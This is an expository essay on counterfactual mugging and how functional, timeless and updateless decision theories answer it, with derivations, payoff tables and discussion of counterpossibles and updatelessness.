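# Counterfactual mugging in Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory

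## The problem and what the FDT papers say about it

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. A coin has been tossed, and because of how it landed, a being who can predict your behaviour asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. If the coin had landed the other way, the being would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 in your current situation. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether you should pay.

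Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT), a theory of rational choice, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI studied problems of this kind because computer programs are easier to copy and predict than people are, so AI systems will probably often deal with others who have predicted what they will do. FDT implies that you should pay the $100 in counterfactual mugging, but this verdict doesn't appear in the papers that introduced the theory.

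### Nesov's problem

The problem comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post by Vladimir Nesov (2009) on the discussion forum LessWrong. In the post, a being called Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Omega adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000 if and only if you would have paid on tails. It can work out what you would have done on tails even when the coin lands heads.

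The prediction matters only on heads. On tails, Omega asks everybody for the money without announcing a prediction about them. You are free to refuse, but if you do, you would not have collected on heads. One early commenter under the post missed that Omega also asks people who will refuse, and decided that the puzzle was a trick because if Omega has calculated that you will pay, then you will pay, and there is nothing left to decide.

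A person disposed to pay gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, while a person disposed to refuse neither gains nor loses anything. Before the toss, it is better to be the payer, by an average of $4,950 by Nesov's calculation. Once the coin has landed tails, the payer is $100 worse off.

Nesov adds several stipulations, and it is worth going through them, because each removes an easy way out of the puzzle.

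You know that Omega is completely honest. Otherwise you would have an excellent reason to keep your money, since a stranger who asks for $100 because you nearly won a prize is probably a swindler. Commenters tested this assumption by raising the stakes. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so Omega asks you to murder fifteen people. Someone replied that you are then more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. That seems right, but it is a reason to doubt the story and doesn't settle what to do if the story is true.

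A related worry involves a rival being, named No-mega by one commenter, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If you thought you were equally likely to meet either being, you would have no reason to prepare yourself to pay. This is a sensible point about which habits to cultivate in advance, but in Nesov's problem Omega is standing in front of you and you have no evidence that No-mega exists.

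You also learn about the game only after the coin toss. If Omega had proposed it beforehand, you would be choosing whether to risk $100 for an even chance of winning $10,000, and existing decision theories already recommend taking that bet.

You also had no chance to bind yourself beforehand. Nesov describes how you might have done so by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refuse Omega. On tails, you would then have to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and paying Omega would be ordinary prudence. LessWrong's wiki entry on the problem records general agreement that anyone able to precommit should do so, but people disagree about what to do if you didn't.

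Nesov stipulates that Omega never makes the offer again. If Omega turned up every week, paying today might improve your chances of getting the $10,000 next time, and you could treat the $100 as an investment. According to the same LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say yes once they imagine Omega as a regular part of their surroundings who often makes such offers. That may be true, but their answer may then depend on future income, which Nesov's stipulation rules out.

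Nesov also rules out other side benefits by stipulating that nothing else in the world will go differently because you paid. A commenter's everyday version shows why he needs to. A sweepstakes company comes to your street selling its last two tickets for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob would like his $100 back. Some readers said at once that they would pay him. But another commenter pointed out that you want to keep Bob's friendship and have him do you such favours again. Neither reason applies to Omega, who is not your friend and won't be back.

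The last stipulation is for readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If the coin were a quantum coin, a payer could console herself that another version of her was collecting $10,000 in another branch. Nesov therefore asks us to suppose that the coin lands the same way in almost all branches, so that for practical purposes no version of her gets the money.

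### Newcomb's problem and three theories

Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about prediction, helps show why theories of rational choice disagree about counterfactual mugging. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. You stand before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that you would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. You may take both boxes or only box B.

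According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news, given what you have observed. If you learned that you had taken only box B, you would be 99% confident of getting the million, for an expected $990,000. If you learned that you had taken both boxes, you would expect only about $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best causal effects, given what you have observed. Nothing you do now can alter what is in box B. However likely you think it is that the box is full, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only box B, so you take both. Because the predictor can follow this reasoning too, causal decision theorists usually get only $1,000.

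Under FDT, as under EDT, you should take one box, but the argument is different. Yudkowsky and Soares think of an agent as running a decision function, a fixed rule that turns beliefs, goals and observations into an action. In their view, you should choose whichever output of that function leads to the best outcome. To predict you so well, the predictor must have modelled your function somehow, so your act and the prediction both depend on it, although neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that are both adding 6288 and 1048. If both work, both show 7336. When an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, she imagines her function giving a different output, and therefore a different prediction and, most likely, an empty box B.

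A predictor's accuracy isn't enough to produce this result. The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) contains a variation on Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes. The prediction about her is probably correct, but it would have been the same whatever her decision function had returned.

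In Omega's problem, you have seen that the coin landed tails. Paying would only lose you $100, so a causal decision theorist refuses. An evidential decision theorist also refuses, because given tails, learning that you have paid tells you only that you are $100 poorer. The LessWrong entry gives both verdicts and lists updateless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT, as paying. It gives no verdict for FDT.

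Nor can one infer FDT's answer to counterfactual mugging directly from its answer to Newcomb's problem, because a person who takes one box usually leaves with a million dollars, while a person who pays Omega gets nothing in return.

### What the papers discuss instead

In the May 2018 text of *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares work through nine numbered dilemmas:

- a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin
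- Newcomb's problem
- the smoking lesion problem
- Parfit's hitchhiker
- a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes
- the cosmic ray problem
- the XOR blackmail
- Death in Damascus
- the mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares add two unnumbered cases in their conclusion, about voting and going to the gym. They don't include counterfactual mugging among their cases or mention it anywhere else in the paper.

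Yudkowsky and Soares knew about counterfactual mugging. They cite Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which proposes updateless decision theory and uses the mugging as its first example. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky had also included the mugging in a 2009 list of problems that his own earlier theory couldn't solve.

Some of the nine dilemmas come close to counterfactual mugging. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The FDT agent pays, even though she is already safe and the driver has no way to make her. This resembles paying Omega, because in both cases the agent pays when she can no longer gain anything by it. But the hitchhiker was rescued because she is the sort of person who pays, whereas an agent who pays Omega on tails has gained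 nothing from being that sort of person.

The mechanical blackmail problem comes closer still. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An FDT agent refuses, so a perfect predictor leaves her alone. Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. With probability 0.0009 she wrongly predicts payment and starts the program against someone who will refuse. The FDT agent still refuses, because a refuser loses $900 on average, whereas a payer loses $1,000 every time.

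When the unlucky agent receives the letter, the program is running. She knows that the blackmailer has blundered and that $1,000 would save her $1,000,000. She still refuses to pay, because refusing is the better response on average over all the ways things might have gone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, even where it means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". The agent takes a certain loss for the sake of situations she knows she is not in, which is what Omega asks of you. It would be hard to accept this verdict and then object to paying Omega on the ground that the coin has already landed, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not make this comparison.

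The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* doesn't discuss the mugging either. Its cases include several variations on Death in Damascus, in which a man tries to avoid Death, who can predict where he will go, as well as XOR blackmail, Newcomb's problem and two cases about whether to kill. Here Levinstein and Soares explain their selection. They wanted cases with "relatively unambiguously correct verdicts", and they decline to rest their argument even on Newcomb's problem, because intuitions about it are so divided. By that standard, the counterfactual mugging would have been a poor choice.

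Something similar may explain the omission from the earlier paper, though this is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares already expected resistance to what they had included, and they were right. They concede that refusing the blackmailer and leaving $1,000 in a transparent box are "odd conclusions". *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by a philosopher who refereed their article for a journal, says that the editors rejected it because serious problems remained after an earlier round of revisions. The referee had recommended another chance to revise, but also thought the theory wrong. Adding another verdict that many readers would find absurd would have done little to help the paper.

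Outside the two papers, the closest thing to an explicit statement is Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a long unfinished draft by Yudkowsky and others, last updated in August 2022. Its formula for FDT selects a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, and the draft calls the theory "updateless" for this reason. Updateless decision theory is named for the same feature, and its case for paying Omega depends on it. But the draft's example here is the absent-minded driver, who can't remember whether he has already passed a certain intersection. It goes on to discuss elections, bargaining and nuclear threats without mentioning the mugging.

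Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have written that FDT, under that name, recommends paying the $100, so readers have to work out its recommendation from the theory's defining equation.

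## How FDT's equation yields payment

FDT's defining equation relies on subjunctive dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. If you see 7336 on one, you can be fairly sure the other shows it too. If you imagine the sum coming to something else, you should imagine both displays changing.

Subjunctive dependence is narrower than correlation and wider than causation. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so the colours don't depend on each other. A scribe's copy of the Paris calculator's output depends on that output both causally and subjunctively. Dependence can also be imperfect, since a cosmic ray might strike a circuit, or a predictor might use a rough model of you.

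In counterfactual mugging, one calculator is your brain and the other is whatever Omega uses to predict you. Both compute how you respond when Omega asks for $100 after tails. If the coin lands heads, Omega doesn't ask you for money, so only its calculator runs. Omega uses the result to decide whether to pay you.

### The equation

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT's rule for choosing an action as follows:

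FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- P is the agent's probability distribution over the ways things might be.
- G is a graph of what depends on what, including subjunctive dependence as well as causation.
- x is what the agent has observed.
- a is one of the actions open to her, and "argmax over a" picks the action that makes the expression after it largest.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E is its expectation, the average weighted by probability.
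- do is an operator that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of that variable in the graph, and leaves the rest alone.

The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the equation. On the left it is the action that the theory recommends, and on the right it names a variable in the agent's own model that stands for whatever her decision function returns on those inputs. So the model has to contain a variable for the calculation she is performing. She can reason about this variable without knowing its value, despite the apparent circularity, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that represent themselves in this way.

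The important difference for the mugging is where x appears in each theory's equation. CDT's expression is E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), so a causal decision theorist intervenes on her physical act and conditions her probabilities on having observed x. In FDT's equation, x appears only in the name of the variable the agent intervenes on. A different observation changes which node of the graph she intervenes on but leaves P unchanged. She can therefore respond differently to different observations, but she still counts the possibilities that her observation has ruled out when she weighs her options. Levinstein and Soares adopt the same arrangement in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where observations are among the inputs to the agent's algorithm.

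### A graph for Omega's game

Yudkowsky and Soares never draw a graph for counterfactual mugging. The following one is a derivation, using the method they apply to their own dilemmas. It needs five nodes:

- **Coin** is heads or tails, with probability 0.5 each.
- **Function** is FDT(P, G, tails), the output of your decision function on the input "asked after tails". It is either "pay" or "refuse".
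- **Prediction** is what Omega expects you to do if asked after tails. It depends on Function.
- **Act** is what you do. On tails it matches Function, and on heads you have nothing to do.
- **V** is your payoff. On heads you get $10,000 if Prediction is "pay" and nothing otherwise. On tails you lose $100 if Act is "pay" and nothing otherwise.

No arrow runs from Function to Coin, because nothing about how you decide affects a fair coin.

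You have seen tails, so you intervene on the Function node. If you set it to "pay", Prediction and Act both become "pay" while Coin keeps its probabilities, so the expected value is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If you set it to "refuse", Omega predicts the refusal, so you get nothing on heads and lose nothing on tails, and the expected value is $0. FDT therefore recommends paying.

Nesov reaches the same $4,950 by considering the game from before the toss. FDT's equation gives that figure after the toss as well, because seeing tails determines which node you use but doesn't change the 50% probability the equation assigns to each side of the coin.

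Keeping the coin at even odds, even though you can see how it landed, matches how the FDT papers treat chance events in their XOR blackmail case. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An infallible and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. If she knows she will refuse, she can infer from the letter that she has termites. Yet when Levinstein and Soares calculate the value of refusing, they use the probability of termites from before the letter arrived, and include cases in which it never arrives. Her algorithm has no influence on whether she has termites, so its output doesn't change their probability.

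Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that paying costs $1,000 more than refusing, whether or not there are termites. This slightly overstates the cost, because someone who would pay never gets the letter if the house has termites, and so never pays in that case. Refusing is still better as long as there is some chance that the house has no termites.

### How good Omega has to be

Nesov's Omega makes no mistakes, but paying can be better even if Omega's predictions are only slightly more accurate than chance. Suppose that Omega predicts correctly with probability p, whether the agent would pay or refuse. Errors matter only on heads, since on tails Omega asks everybody for $100. A payer collects the $10,000 with probability p if the coin lands heads, so paying is worth 5,000p − 50 dollars on average. A refuser collects it on heads only if Omega wrongly takes her for a payer, so refusing is worth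 5,000(1 − p) dollars on average. Paying is better when p is greater than 0.505.

| Accuracy of Omega's prediction | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,950 | $0 |
| 0.99 | $4,900 | $50 |
| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 |

FDT recommends paying if Omega is more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment when you are a payer than when you are a refuser. The threshold is this low because $100 is only 1% of $10,000. A friend who is modestly good at reading people might meet it.

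An FDT agent pays only if Omega's accuracy comes from a prediction that depends on the agent's decision function. If Omega based its predictions on eye colour and happened to be right 99% of the time, there would be no arrow from Function to Prediction. Paying would then lose $100 on tails and change nothing on heads, so an FDT agent would refuse.

### Two cases from the paper

In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the equation applies to an agent who can already see how things turned out. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 in box A after seeing both boxes full. She is right 99% of the time. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

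An FDT agent intervenes on her function's output for the input "full". If that output is "take one box", there is a 99% chance that box B is full and she gets $1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that the predictor errs and leaves box B empty. Her function's output for "empty" then determines her action, and she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The expected value is $990,010. If the output for "full" is instead "take both", there is a 1% chance of $1,001,000, which contributes $10,010, and a 99% chance of $1,000, which contributes $990. The expected value is $11,000, so she takes one box.

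The paper's version of this calculation contains two errors. The first is a harmless misprint, "$110,00" instead of $10,010. The second is the condition OBS = full in the formula just before it. If the agent conditioned on seeing a full box, taking both boxes would beat taking one by $1,000, which would reverse FDT's verdict. The condition must be a mistake, because Yudkowsky and Soares have just explained that their agent doesn't condition on what she observes, and their arithmetic includes cases in which the box is empty.

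In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give a formula for FDT that has no such condition. They attribute one-boxing in this problem to the condition's absence, not to FDT's unusual notion of dependence.

Mechanical blackmail is closer to the mugging, at least when the blackmailer can make mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an earlier version, in which a researcher threatens an AI system that trades on the stock market. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system at least $150 million each unless the system wires him $100 million. He predicts the system perfectly and releases the virus only if it will pay, so a system that refuses never receives the demand. Yudkowsky and Soares's later version allows errors, so an agent who refuses can still receive the blackmail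 letter.

If the agent's function returns "pay" on receiving the letter, the blackmailer always threatens her and she always loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer threatens her only by mistake, with probability e, and she then loses $1,000,000. Refusing is therefore better when e is below 0.1%. At the paper's first error rate, 0.09%, refusing costs her $900 on average.

Yudkowsky and Soares then write that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. That can't be right, since refusing would cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which would make the average cost $1,100.

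Refusing the blackmail requires a much larger sacrifice than paying Omega. An unlucky agent who refuses gives up $999,000 that she could have saved, to follow a policy that is better by $100 on average. An agent who pays Omega on tails gives up $100 to follow a policy that is better by $4,950 on average.

In the paper's transparent-box and blackmail cases, the agent's disposition affects which situation she ends up in. An agent who would take both boxes will probably never see a full one, and an agent who would refuse the blackmailer will probably never get a letter. In the mugging, however, Omega's coin lands tails just as often for payers as for refusers. One could therefore defend the paper's two verdicts on the ground that the right disposition usually keeps the agent out of bad situations, but this defence wouldn't extend to the mugging. FDT's equation doesn't allow for this distinction,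 because it counts the value of every possibility in P, regardless of how the agent's disposition contributes to it.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The calculation above assumes that P includes the rules of the game but not the result of the toss, although in Nesov's story you learn both at the same time. In their own cases, Yudkowsky and Soares also use a P that already describes the dilemma. If P instead described what you believed before Omega appeared, it would have to cover other beings you might have met, such as No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega.

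A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* works out what to do if you will meet either Omega or No-mega but don't know which. If the loss is a tenth of the prize, as the commenter assumes, you should commit to paying Omega only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below 9/29, or about 31%. With Nesov's amounts, the threshold is about 33%.

A bigger assumption concerns the graph G, which the equation requires. The mugging's graph has an arrow from Function to Prediction because the story makes that link obvious, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out where such arrows go. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory".

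But a function's outputs are mathematical facts. If your decision function returns "refuse" on the input "asked after tails", then it could not have returned "pay", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. To evaluate paying, you therefore have to ask what would follow if something impossible were true. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of which ones are true.

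Metaphysics aside, it is unclear how a machine would draw the graph. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent who runs it in another programming language or in disguised form. They also consider an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough to handle this opponent, who resembles a fallible Omega.

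Their alternative doesn't use a graph. The agent looks for a formal proof that a given action leads to a given outcome, starting with the best outcome. But in classical logic anything follows from a falsehood. Someone using the method to analyse a program that always chooses "Low" can prove that the program doesn't choose "Medium", and hence that choosing "Medium" would lead to the best outcome, which actually results from choosing "High". Soares and Fallenstein report that the method avoids this error when an agent uses it to analyse itself. Even so, it relies on proofs of definite outcomes and has no obvious way to handle a fair coin.

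Wolfgang Schwarz, the philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's article, raises a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If an FDT agent did the same, she could conclude both that refusing Omega would get her the $10,000 and that it wouldn't. Schwarz adds that her probabilities would become incoherent, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. He wonders why she doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses the action, since such agents could exist.

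Kocurek develops this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He is a causal decision theorist but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. He distinguishes two readings of "if my decision algorithm returned a different output". On the first, "my decision algorithm" refers to the particular function you in fact run, and the supposition is impossible. On the second, it refers to whichever function you would be running in the imagined situation. This supposition is contingent, since you might have run a different function.

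The two readings are equivalent only if you are certain that you would still be running your actual function if its output were different. Kocurek calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness and thinks it rarely holds for people, who mostly don't know what their decision algorithm is. It may hold for an AI system that can read its own source code.

For such a system, Kocurek surveys several accounts of counterpossibles and favours one on which supposing something impossible changes the interpretation of the words used to state it. In reply to Schwarz's worry about coherence, he distinguishes the agent's own "not" and "and" from those of the theorist describing her. Her probabilities can then obey the usual laws as stated with the theorist's connectives, even while she supposes a contradiction as stated with her own. Kocurek admits that this leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable.

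He doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but his contingent reading carries over to it easily. Suppose that your decision algorithm, whatever it may be, returned "pay" when asked after tails. Omega predicts what you would do, so it would have predicted payment, and the chance of heads would be unchanged. The expected values of paying and refusing are still $4,950 and $0, and we have supposed nothing impossible. For human agents, then, counterpossibles don't seem to be a serious obstacle to FDT's verdict on the mugging.

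Kocurek's formula has no separate place for observations, which creates a different problem. It starts from the agent's probabilities and calculates how they would shift if her algorithm returned a given output. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, this can work even if she starts out certain that box B is full, since the predictor would probably have left the box empty if her algorithm returned "take both". But if she starts out certain that Omega's coin landed tails, heads still has probability zero on the supposition that her algorithm returns "pay", so paying is worth −$100. The formula gives $4,950 only if it starts from the probabilities she had before she saw the coin.

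## Why the answer depends on not updating: TDT, UDT and FDT

FDT's equation values paying Omega at $4,950 because it averages over heads and tails, even though you have seen the coin land tails. Suppose you keep the same graph and still intervene on your decision function, but first update P on tails. Heads then has probability zero. Omega's prediction still changes with your choice, but Omega uses it only if the coin lands heads. Paying is therefore worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so on this calculation you should refuse.

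An agent who reasons in this way agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if she paid, Omega would have predicted it. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where she has seen nothing that tells her what is in box B, and she cooperates with her twin in the prisoner's dilemma. She refuses to pay Omega only because the prediction can no longer earn her anything. So an agent who chooses the output of her decision function will pay only if she also makes that choice using the odds from before the toss.

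If Omega predicts perfectly, paying is better whenever the probability of heads used in the calculation is above 1/101, or just under 1%. Even an updating agent would therefore pay if she thought there was a 2% chance that Omega was lying about the coin, which had really landed heads, and that the prize was still to come. Nesov rules this out by specifying that Omega is completely honest.

### From timeless to updateless decision theory

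Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty with his earlier theory, timeless decision theory (TDT). *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) extends the causal networks that decision theorists already used so that they can represent uncertainty about the results of related computations. A TDT agent treats herself as one such computation. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with another TDT agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

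In 2009, before he had published the theory, Yudkowsky discussed a version of the mugging with a $1,000 payment and a $1,000,000 prize. He thought you should pay, since an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. But he had no general theory that implied you should. He pointed out that by the time Omega asks, you already know you won't get the million. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, and then act on that decision even though he did know, but he had no good formal way to express this.

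Yudkowsky said at the same time that TDT could handle Parfit's hitchhiker, even though the hitchhiker also knows that she is already safe. The driver's judgement depends on the hitchhiker's computation, so when she supposes that she won't pay, she can also suppose that the driver left her in the desert. But Omega's coin doesn't depend on anybody's computation, so supposing that you will act differently can't change how it landed.

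The Alignment Forum entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes TDT and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) as two ways of acting on what you would have committed yourself to. A TDT agent asks what she would have committed to given everything she has observed so far, while a UDT agent asks the same question without any of those observations. A TDT agent who knows that the coin landed tails has no reason to commit to losing $100, so the entry lists TDT as refusing, whereas it lists UDT as paying.

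LessWrong's old wiki entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, says instead that TDT's answer "seems undefined". Refusal seems the better reading, because if a TDT agent updates before she compares her options, she is comparing −$100 with $0, which is well defined. The wiki's wording may reflect Yudkowsky's position, since he believed that you should pay but couldn't derive that answer from his theory.

Yudkowsky argues in TDT's favour that causal and evidential decision-makers would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems if they could. Counterfactual mugging is awkward for this argument because a TDT agent who expected to meet Omega would, before the coin toss, choose to imitate a UDT agent.

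### How UDT reaches payment

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks you to imagine that you are the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output. It also has a list of programs that describe ways the world might be, with a probability for each and preferences about how they run. It chooses in three steps:

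1. It takes a possible output and supposes that S returns that output on X.
2. It works out how each program would then run. This includes programs that never call S themselves but contain something logically equivalent to it, such as an accurate prediction.
3. It averages the value of the results, using the probabilities it started with, and repeats the process for every other output. It returns the output with the highest average.

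Dai writes the mugging as a short program that runs once for each side of the coin, with a weight of 0.5 on each run. His Omega asks for money on heads, but the payoffs here swap the sides to match Nesov's version. The AI starts with $100. If S returns "pay" when asked, the AI ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", the AI keeps its $100 either way. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, the same margin as under FDT.

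The algorithm never sets the probability of heads to zero. Dai allows it to ignore a program only if the program never calls S with input X and doesn't otherwise depend on what S returns for X. Nobody asks the AI for money in the heads run, so an updating agent would discard that run. But Omega's prediction in that run depends on what S returns when asked for money, so a UDT agent has to take that run into account.

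A UDT agent can still learn from evidence. In Dai's second example, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones. The AI predicts the colour of each ball before it is drawn, and scores higher the more probability it gave to the right colour. After one red ball, the best output is a 4/9 probability of red, the same answer updating would give. This is because S receives a different input if the first ball was white, so its output for "one red ball so far" has no effect in those cases. Updating and not updating give different answers in the mugging because what Omega does on heads depends on how you would respond to tails.

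*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from 2010, offers a more intuitive picture, in which you are all your copies at once until you learn which one you are. This helps explain the case of someone who wakes up not knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday, but it is less helpful for the mugging, where you know which way the coin landed. The post adds that this knowledge makes no difference because the theory is updateless, which is true but gives no reason to adopt the theory.

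Yudkowsky came to think there might be an argument that anyone who expects counterfactual muggings must adopt Dai's theory, unless somebody found a simpler algorithm that pays. He still found the theory very hard to accept, because it seemed to him to require either a controversial assumption about what you can infer from your own existence or giving up such inferences entirely.

### How far FDT follows UDT

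FDT's equation does not condition on what the agent has observed, so FDT, like UDT, does not update. Yudkowsky and Soares confirm this when they explain the transparent boxes, writing that their FDT agent, Fiona, "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution". When they discuss blackmail, they consider the objection that she should update on having received the letter, and reply that she does respond to evidence, by changing where in her graph she intervenes. They also say that FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act, and before the toss anyone would want to commit to paying Omega.

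FDT's equation and worked examples should count for more than two details that suggest its agents update. The first is a passage before the equations, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent's model of the world might be "a full Bayesian probability distribution updated on her observations thus far". If Fiona used such a distribution as her P, she would refuse to pay Omega. But the passage is about agents in general, including those who follow EDT and are supposed to update. The second is the condition OBS = full in the transparent-box formula, which is weak evidence because the calculation that follows doesn't use it.

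Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for not updating, however, covers fewer cases than their equation. They say that an agent should consider that if her action were different, she might have made different observations. This is true of a blackmail letter or a full box, but not of Omega's coin. One could therefore accept their reason and stop updating only on observations that depend on one's own decision function, a position that only their equation rules out. An agent who did this would reach the same verdict as Fiona in all nine of the paper's numbered dilemmas, but would still refuse to pay Omega.

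Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy and then apply it to what she sees. They leave this out because, as far as they can tell, it matters only in dilemmas with several agents. UDT was revised in a similar way. According to the Alignment Forum entry, agents compare actions in the first version, UDT 1.0, and policies in UDT 1.1.

In the mugging, it makes no difference whether the agent compares single outputs or whole policies, because only one observation calls for a decision, so "pay" and "refuse" are in effect the only two policies. It would matter if Omega asked for $100 whichever way the coin landed, and afterwards gave the agent $10,000 if and only if it had predicted that she would pay in both cases. Always paying would then be worth $9,900, never paying would be worth $0, and paying on only one side would lose $50 on average.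 An agent who chooses one output at a time, and expects to refuse on heads, may see no point in paying on tails. If she also expects to refuse on tails, she may refuse on heads for the same reason. An agent who compares whole policies would pay in both cases, because that policy is worth the most.

An agent that chooses between policies is not necessarily updateless. If it updates on the coin having landed tails before it compares policies, it still values "pay if asked" at −$100.

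The 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* ties FDT more closely to its predecessors, calling it a generalization of Dai's UDT and a successor to TDT. Soares and Levinstein's formula for expected utility leaves the agent's observations implicit, so it doesn't settle whether P comes from before or after the toss. In a footnote, they say that their favoured version of FDT differs from CDT in a few more important ways and refer readers to Dai's post for the details. The anonymised manuscript of the paper's later version keeps this footnote but blacks out the reference.

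None of the cases in the paper tests whether an agent should update on the result of a coin toss. In one case, Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow, and for $1 you can buy a truly random coin that lets you choose a city unpredictably. But you decide whether to buy the coin before anyone tosses it, so you have no result to update on. In the XOR blackmail, paying is worse under Soares and Levinstein's formula whatever the probability of termites, so updating that probability wouldn't change their verdict.

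MIRI says in its announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2017), that TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". It also says that FDT makes fewer philosophical commitments than UDT, and that MIRI's researchers tend to hold views about updatelessness that go beyond FDT. This leaves some room for a looser FDT that takes no position on the mugging. But it would be strange to call conditioning on observations a mistake and then condition on the coin having landed tails.

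### Updating and dependence as separate questions

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by how an agent evaluates an option and whether she updates. She can treat the option as evidence, consider its physical effects, or consider its logical effects as well, as an FDT agent does. An "updateful" agent chooses an action given what she has observed, while an updateless agent chooses a rule for responding to observations and doesn't condition on any of them. Combining these distinctions gives six theories. The last column below shows the results of applying their formulas to the mugging, assuming that Omega predicts by examining the agent.

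| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate | refuse |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect | refuse |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate | pay |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect | pay |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate | pay |

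In the transparent-box column, all the updateful theories recommend two boxes and all the updateless ones recommend one, so MacDermott and colleagues attribute FDT's one-boxing there to updatelessness. The theories divide the same way on the mugging. An agent who accepts FDT's account of dependence but updates on seeing tails follows updateful FDT, which resembles TDT as MIRI describes it.

Updateless CDT shows how much of FDT an agent needs in order to pay. An agent who follows it considers what would happen if her decision rule were physically different. If Omega examined her to make its prediction, a different rule would have led to a different prediction, so she pays, for the usual expected gain of $4,950. She doesn't need any logical notion of dependence to reach that decision.

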